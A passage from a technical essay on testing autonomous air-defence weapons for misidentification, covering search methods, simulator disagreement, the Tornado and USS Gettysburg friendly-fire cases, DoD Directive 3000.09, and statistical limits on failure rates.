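For the second change, Corso and colleagues counted a collision as a failure only if the car had responded improperly for more than a chosen share of the run. They judged this using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that determines whether a car responds properly to a dangerous situation. In a test with one pedestrian, the car was at fault in all the collisions found this way, and in most of them it behaved improperly for over a quarter of the time.

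The printed formula for this reward seems to have a sign error. It penalises a safe run more if the car behaved worse, but the researchers wanted to steer the search towards bad behaviour.

Both changes make the results more useful for repairs but can make them less representative. Pedestrians walking up to stopped cars may well have been the most likely failure in that simulation, since the ordinary reward favours likely failures. A tester who wants to know how often a weapon will fire on an airliner has to count the unavoidable cases too.

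The variety bonus would also need a different measure of distance for weapons. An airliner can fly the same path in a sensor failure as in an identity swap, so comparing flight paths would count the two as the same failure. Comparing the events that led to the wrong label, such as the history of class scores and the messages on the data link, would distinguish them. But the agent can earn this bonus only for failures it can cause, so it still needs some control over the link.

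### Impossible scenarios and simulators that disagree

Some failures found in simulation could never happen in service. If the generator sets an airliner's speed, turn rate and radar cross-section separately, it may produce an aircraft that turns like a fighter and reflects radar like a missile. If the weapon then engaged that aircraft, the falsification search would count as having found a failure.

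Weighting failures by p, the tester's operational distribution, removes a physically impossible failure only if p gives it zero probability. A normal distribution over speed gives every speed some probability, however unrealistic. The tester therefore needs to set explicit limits on which combinations are physically possible, and should check the failures with the largest weights by hand.

Errors in the simulator can also affect the reference data. Wang and colleagues found unusual sideways movement in a few of the real collisions that their diffusion model didn't reproduce. They traced it to abnormal steering after the vehicles had collided.

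A scenario can fail in one simulator and pass in another. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The results matched in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 per cent for another. Most of these matches were passes, and only 1.7 per cent of all scenarios failed in both simulators. That is about 4 to 7 per cent of the scenarios that failed in at least one.

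The detailed simulator is also a model, so it may be wrong when the two disagree. But the low overlap means a tester shouldn't treat a failure as representative just because one simulator produced it. Sorokin and colleagues train a model to predict where the simulators will disagree, then run those scenarios in the detailed simulator.

This matters particularly for a wrong-class search because simple simulators often leave out perception. The simple simulator for one of the driving systems supplied the true positions of obstacles instead of sensor data. A weapons simulator that likewise supplied the true class of each object could not produce path A. The best evidence from a military vehicle is still the trial at Keyport, where two of the five pairs of scenarios that Mullins and colleagues chose matched their simulation's predictions.

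### A Tornado that looked like a missile

Investigations of real misidentifications are another check, because they show which conditions a search would have needed to include. On 22 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

The Patriot's computer classified tracks partly by flight profile and partly by whether they answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, an automatic radio query that friendly aircraft should answer. The forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)* quotes the UK inquiry's finding that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad and covered many missiles from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent.

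According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query, received no answer and fired in self-defence. FlightGlobal reported that the battery was operating in autonomous mode because parts of its communications system were still on the way to the Gulf. But the crew made the decision to fire, so the battery was not autonomous in the sense of engaging without human approval.

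The two countries emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the US account, in which the Tornado was misidentified because its transponder failed, and the crew that fired on it followed existing procedures. The UK defence minister, Ivor Caplin (2004), told Parliament that there was no single cause. He listed the IFF failure, the wide criteria and rules of engagement that did too little to protect friendly aircraft.

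A search guided by a surrogate score could probably have found this failure, though this is an inference because the published findings don't describe such a search. Engineers had programmed the criteria into the computer, so a tester with access to them could have measured how close a flight profile came to meeting them, as in the first view. But a working transponder's reply would have protected the aircraft on almost any flight path, so the tester would have had to include a silent transponder among the inputs. With that included, random sampling of friendly aircraft coming in to land might have found the failure quickly, because the criteria were so broad.

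The case also shows a danger in basing rewards on blame. If a tester had excused the weapon whenever an aircraft failed to answer, the search would have discarded this failure as unavoidable, but the UK inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter.

The Register (2004) mentions another such accident, in which a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

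### Two jets that no longer looked friendly

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy Super Hornets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe what the Navy's investigators found:

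1. Link 16, the data link that the ships and aircraft used to share positions and other information, had worked poorly for weeks. It failed completely for about three hours that evening.
2. The ship's IFF system had several intermittent faults. Sometimes it showed old data, and sometimes it failed to match its results with tracks from another network.
3. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. A radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems as well.
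4. Members of the ship's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets carried the label "unknown" instead of "friendly".
5. The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, which Houthi forces had been firing at the strike group, and the captain decided to engage.

TWZ also reports that the crew on watch did not know the IFF system was not working. After the first report of a possible mistake, the officer responsible for the battle watch took almost five minutes to order a halt.

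In its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy emphasised people more than equipment. It blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a crew that didn't challenge mistakes forcefully enough. The investigators also concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. But a Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF equipment problem had affected ships across the fleet, not just the Gettysburg.

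A surrogate score is much less likely to have led a search to this failure, though this too is an inference. A classifier margin would have shown little if the tester had varied only sensor noise, because the jets lost their friendly label through faults in the systems that identify them. The faults were also mostly on or off. The crew would probably have known that the jets were friendly if either the data link or the IFF system had been working, so switching off only one would have left the result unchanged.

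The count of remaining steps from the first view might have worked better. Suppose the score is the number of protections still in place, including the data link, the IFF system, an accurate list of aircraft in the air and a timely order to hold fire. Each fault then lowers the score by one, so the search can make progress before the weapon fires. But the tester has to think of all these protections first and represent the crew's beliefs in the simulator. In a fully autonomous weapon, an outdated flight list could have the same effect as the crew's belief that everyone had landed.

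The probabilities would also be hard to set. If the data link and the IFF system fail independently, each 10 per cent of the time, both are down 1 per cent of the time. If poor maintenance or a shared software fault always makes them fail together, both are down 10 per cent of the time. A tester who assumed independence could therefore make this kind of failure look ten times too rare, even with the correct failure rate for each system.

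### Deciding what the search can change

The two cases suggest that testers should include faults in identification systems as well as sensor noise. The investigators' published findings did not attribute the misidentification in either case to random sensor noise like that on path A. Both failures are more like path B because the system lacked correct information about a track's identity, although neither involved a swap between two tracks.

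Two incidents can't show how common each kind of failure would be in a new weapon. Both involved friendly military aircraft, which normally identify themselves electronically, so it isn't surprising that identification faults played a large part. Both systems had human crews, and the Patriot relied on programmed criteria. A neural network might misclassify aircraft more often because of noise or unfamiliar conditions.

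A more recent incident may eventually add evidence. The US military said an F-16 went down in the Middle East on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to The Daily News' *‘Incorrect targeting’ cited in US jet crash* (2026). In that first statement, the military didn't explain what caused the mistake, so testers can't yet use the incident to choose search inputs.

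Testers can also look for routes to failure before any accident happens. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) does this for AI systems that would assist air-defence crews. It divides an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing the result, and lists safety concerns at each stage. One of its diagrams shows how problems with training data could lead to an attack on something that isn't hostile.

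A tester could turn such a list and the causes from accident reports into settings for the scenario generator. For the Tornado, these would include a silent transponder, a landing approach and a battery without its usual communications. For the Gettysburg, they would include a data-link outage, intermittent IFF faults, reduced radar coverage and an outdated list of aircraft in the air.

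## What a weapons tester needs: one counterexample, a likely failure or a rate

Even if a scenario generator covers all these faults, the campaign's results may not suit the decision they are meant to inform. An engineer repairing the weapon, a planner choosing live trials and an official deciding whether to field the weapon each need a different kind of result.

The engineer needs one reproducible counterexample, and its probability hardly matters. If a search on path A finds a wrong label at z = 5.5, the engineer can trace the error and correct it, even though z would exceed 5.5 in only about 2 of every 100 million scenarios. For the official, the same counterexample shows only that the failure rate is above zero, which everyone would already have assumed.

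| Decision | Result needed | Most suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a fault | One repeatable counterexample | Rewritten rule for readable software, fire margin for a classifier, fitted boundary model for a sealed system |
| Choose repairs to make first, or live trials | Likely failures of each kind | Samples from the failure distribution, adaptive stress testing |
| Approve fielding | Failure rate, with its uncertainty | Direct sampling, importance sampling, splitting |

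Using a method for the wrong decision can lead to serious mistakes. In the truck experiment, adaptive stress testing was the most efficient way to produce collisions, but an official who assumed those collisions were typical would have worried about the wrong sensor errors.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on fielding such weapons. One of its stated purposes is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of US operations.

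Firing on an airliner labelled "missile" clearly fits this definition, but some wrong-class engagements don't. If the weapon labels a hostile bomber "missile" and shoots it down, the class is wrong, but the commander may well have wanted the bomber destroyed. The search rule used so far forbids engaging anything whose true class is not hostile. Under that rule the bomber run counts as safe, which keeps the rule close to the directive.

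The directive lists software errors, degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. Both paths in the invented example therefore count, and a tester can't excuse a failure because an enemy provoked it.

The directive defines minimising failures as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It explicitly does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging. A list of counterexamples can't show that a probability is acceptable, so the tester needs a rate or at least an upper limit on one. The tester also has to measure how often the weapon fails to engage real missiles, because a weapon can always reduce wrong-class engagements by firing less.

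The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A sensible threshold would depend on how often the weapon encounters the situation. Suppose a battery watches 300 airliners a day, or about 110,000 a year, and each counts as one scenario. At a failure rate of 1 in a million, the battery would engage about one airliner every nine years. At the example's rate of 1.01 in 10,000, it would engage about 11 a year.

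Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that testing has assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including possible adversary actions. The invented air-defence system might not need this review. The directive exempts weapons that defend staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage equipment rather than people and a supervising operator can stop an engagement. But the directive's testing requirements still apply to exempt weapons.

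These rules may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and according to Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), the government had still not published a new version in late September.

Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked what would offset those risks if the update compressed testing and evaluation. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved a defence bill on 10 June with rules emphasising human judgment. Small Wars Journal describes a provision in the Senate's version that would write the 2023 directive into law.

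### Search methods in the Pentagon's guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives more practical advice. Two of its sections cover finding failures, but neither gives a search objective for categorical failures such as a wrong label.

The guidebook's section on automated outlier search and boundary testing recommends two kinds of tool. Outlier detection looks for results far from the mean or median, using measures such as z-scores (the number of standard deviations from the mean). Boundary search looks for regions where a model's output changes rapidly, often by measuring its variability or gradient. The guidebook recommends using these regions to choose where to run real-world tests. Its listed tools include the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which Mullins and others described in 2017.

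Both ideas work best when the output is a number. A label has no mean, and a boundary search on pass-or-fail results has nothing to guide it toward a failure until at least one run has failed, because every result is the same.

The other section covers failure path testing, which is closer to what path B requires. Testers list conditions that could make the software fail, then create them deliberately. The guidebook's examples include invalid inputs, network failures, slow responses and race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. A data link that swaps identities when an update arrives late could fit several of these categories.

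However, much of the section concerns whether the software handles errors properly, for example by logging them and recovering. An identity swap may produce no error message. A tester who checked only the error handling could record a pass while the weapon fired on the airliner, so the pass criterion has to include the rule against wrong-class engagements. The guidebook also says that mapping every failure path in a complex system is difficult. It recommends adding tests of failure conditions to the suite that engineers rerun after each software change. Counterexamples from a search would be good candidates for those tests.

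A third section, on what the guidebook calls cognitive instrumentation, recommends building tools into the system that record its internal representations and the steps behind its decisions. These records could supply the missing score. If they include the classifier's score for each class, the tester can calculate the fire margin. A programme would have to ask for these tools early, since they are harder to add to a finished weapon than to design in.

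### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a tester draws n independent scenarios from the operational distribution p and none of them fails. If the failure rate is P, the probability of this happening is

(1 − P)^n ≈ e^(−nP).

The 95 per cent upper limit on P is the value that makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms gives nP = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so

P ≤ about 3/n.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, the tester therefore needs about 3 million clean runs. With 10,000 clean runs, the tester can show only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The example weapon, with its rate of 1.01 in 10,000, would complete 10,000 runs without a failure about 36 per cent of the time. A weapon with that clean record could still engage dozens of airliners a year at the battery described above.

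One failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A tester who sees one failure in 3 million runs can claim only a rate below 1.6 in a million, and would need about 1.7 million more runs without a failure to bring the limit back down to 1 in a million.

Running three million simulations is sometimes feasible. At one second each, they would take 35 days on a single processor or less than an hour on a thousand. Wang and colleagues ran 771 million simulations of their intersection. A detailed simulation of an air-defence engagement could take much longer, and nobody could run 3 million live trials. The limit also applies only to the simulated weapon under the assumed p, and more runs can't reveal a fault that the simulator doesn't contain.

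Even in simulation, testers can invalidate the limit by counting runs that a search chose or by combining runs from different software versions. If a misleading score selected the runs, even 10,000 safe ones are weak evidence about scenarios drawn from p. A repair can introduce a new fault, so strictly the count starts again after each change. The directive also requires appropriate testing of changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests, to check that they haven't degraded critical safety features.

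If a revised directive led programmes to run shorter campaigns, with half as many clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate would be twice as high.

### When an opponent chooses the scenario

An opponent can make any of these rates obsolete by changing p. If an opponent learns that late updates make the data link swap identities, it could jam the link until swaps happen in 1 scenario in 5 instead of 1 in 10,000. The failure rate would rise about 2,000-fold without any change to the weapon. Opponents choose decoys and tactics after studying the weapon, so a rate based on past conditions may not apply in war.

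The objection is correct, but it doesn't make all probabilities meaningless. Let a stand for everything the opponent chooses, such as the power of a jammer or the number of decoys. Noise in the receiver still varies by chance, as do the weather and much of the air traffic. For any fixed a, the tester can define

P_fail(a) = the probability of a wrong-class engagement when the opponent does a.

What the tester lacks is a trustworthy probability for each a. There are at least three ways to proceed without one.

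**The tester can take the worst case over a bounded set**, setting limits on what the opponent can do and reporting the highest P_fail(a) within them. This matches the directive's requirement that weapons work against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", although the directive doesn't define these limits.

The answer can depend heavily on those limits. Suppose jamming increases the standard deviation of the disturbance on path A from 1 to σ. The failure rate is then Φ(−4.75/σ), which is about 1 in a million without jamming, 1 in 1,300 at σ = 1.5 and 1 in 114 at σ = 2. Raising the limit on σ from 1.5 to 2 therefore multiplies the worst-case failure rate by about 11. If the set includes an opponent who can insert false identities into the link at will, the worst-case failure rate approaches 1 for any weapon that relies on the link, and the tester can no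 longer use that rate to compare designs.

A worst case also assumes that the opponent wants this particular failure and knows how to cause it. Someone who jams a radar to hide missiles may shift the classifier's errors in a different direction. Still, P_fail(a) varies gradually with the jammer's power even though each run only passes or fails, so an optimiser can use estimates of it to move towards the worst case.

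**State several distributions and report a rate for each.** These might be peacetime traffic, a jammed data link, and a raid with decoys. An official can then see which conditions make the weapon dangerous and apply separate judgments about how common they will be. Suppose swaps occur in 1 scenario in 10,000 normally and 1 in 100 under jamming. If 1 per cent of all scenarios involve jamming, the overall rate is

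0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002.

Rare jamming would therefore double the number of swaps. An opponent may still do something that is not on the list, but a written list at least makes the omission visible. The directive requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if a modification involves substantially different expected countermeasures. Officials can apply that test more easily if the original approval lists the countermeasures the testers assumed.

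**The tester can report the failures without a rate**, describing each one and the conditions that cause it. For example, the weapon fires on an airliner if the link swaps the airliner's identity and its path comes within 10 kilometres of a defended site. A commander could act on this without knowing a probability, by requiring human approval whenever the link is unreliable. This is the only option when nobody can justify a distribution or a limit. But an official can't judge from the description whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a longer list may mean only that the testers searched harder.

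For fielding decisions, the best default seems to be a failure rate for each of several stated distributions of conditions, with the worst case assumed for settings that an opponent can adjust within known physical limits, such as jamming power. The official can then see what each rate means and what it assumes. The report should include failures that depend on tactics outside the list but give no rate for them, because an invented probability would be more misleading than none.

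### One budget of 10,000 runs

One test campaign can combine the four views. This illustration uses the invented air-defence system and assumes that the tester can see the classifier's scores and has included the data link among the inputs. The exact share of the campaign given to each view is arbitrary.

| Share | Runs | Scenarios | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 3,000 | Drawn from p | 26 per cent chance of at least one failure |
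| Score-guided search | 2,500 | Chosen to reduce the fire margin, or to delay the link's updates | Counterexamples on both paths |
| Mixture proposal | 4,000 | Half drawn from p, half from two altered distributions | About 1,000 failures and an estimate of P_fail |
| Repeats | 500 | 50 of the failures, ten times each | Which failures recur |

The tester starts with the direct runs. They will probably contain no failures, but they show how the score behaves in ordinary safe runs and may expose mistakes in the simulator. The tester then uses the guided runs to look for ways the weapon can fail. The tester reports these failures to the engineers and uses them to help design the next stage, but doesn't count them towards the rate.

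For the rate, the tester uses a mixture proposal, which draws each scenario from one of several distributions chosen at random:

q(x) = 0.5 p(x) + 0.25 q_A(x) + 0.25 q_B(x).

Here q_A shifts the mean of z to 4.75, and q_B makes the link swap identities in half of its runs. Everything else keeps its ordinary distribution. Each failure gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the density of the whole mixture, regardless of which part produced the run. A swap failure has a weight of about 0.0008, and a sensor failure at the threshold has a weight of about 0.00005.

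The mixture should produce about 500 failures on each path. The variance formula from the third view gives a relative error of about 4 per cent for the overall failure probability and 8 per cent for path A alone. With 4,000 direct runs, the relative error would be about 157 per cent.

The share drawn from p protects the estimate against failures that the tester did not expect. Since q(x) is always at least half of p(x), no weight can exceed 2. Suppose a third path can cause a failure at z = 0 without a swap. Under q_A alone, such a failure would be very unlikely to appear, but its weight would be about 79,000. One such failure in 4,000 runs would add about 20 to the estimated probability, though a probability can't exceed 1. Under the mixture, it would add at most 0.0005.

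This share also gives an upper limit on unknown failures. Any kind of failure is at least half as common under q as under p, so the 4,000 mixture runs count as at least 2,000 direct ones. Adding the 3,000 runs from the direct share gives the equivalent of at least 5,000 direct runs. If none of the runs shows a failure outside paths A and B, the combined rate of all other failures is below 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence.

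That limit is about six times the true rate of the two known paths together. The campaign can therefore measure the rate of known failures to within a few per cent and still miss an unknown kind that is several times as common. Using more of the budget on q_A and q_B would make the estimate more precise but weaken the limit on unknown failures.

If the tester doesn't suspect the link and gives q_B's share to q_A, about 5,000 runs still have ordinary values of z, and there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one of them contains a swap. If none does, the limit of 6 in 10,000 is the only sign that the estimate is far too low.

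The tester then checks every run against the original yes-or-no rule, because a negative fire margin doesn't prove that the weapon fired on the airliner and a large one doesn't rule it out. These checks use recorded data, so they require no new simulations.

The last 500 runs repeat selected failures from both paths, with the same settings but new random noise, to show which ones happened by chance. If a failure never recurs, the tester should look for a random event that the settings don't record before passing the case to the engineers.

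The tester can also use the mixture runs to answer part of the objection about opponents. To estimate the failure rate when jamming raises the frequency of swaps to 1 in 100, the tester replaces p with the jammed distribution when calculating the weights. Each swap failure then has a weight of about 0.08 instead of 0.0008, and the estimated rate rises to about 1 in 100, again with a relative error of about 4 per cent. No new runs are needed if jamming changes only how often swaps happen. If it also changes how the weapon behaves after a swap, the tester has to simulate the jammed weapon.
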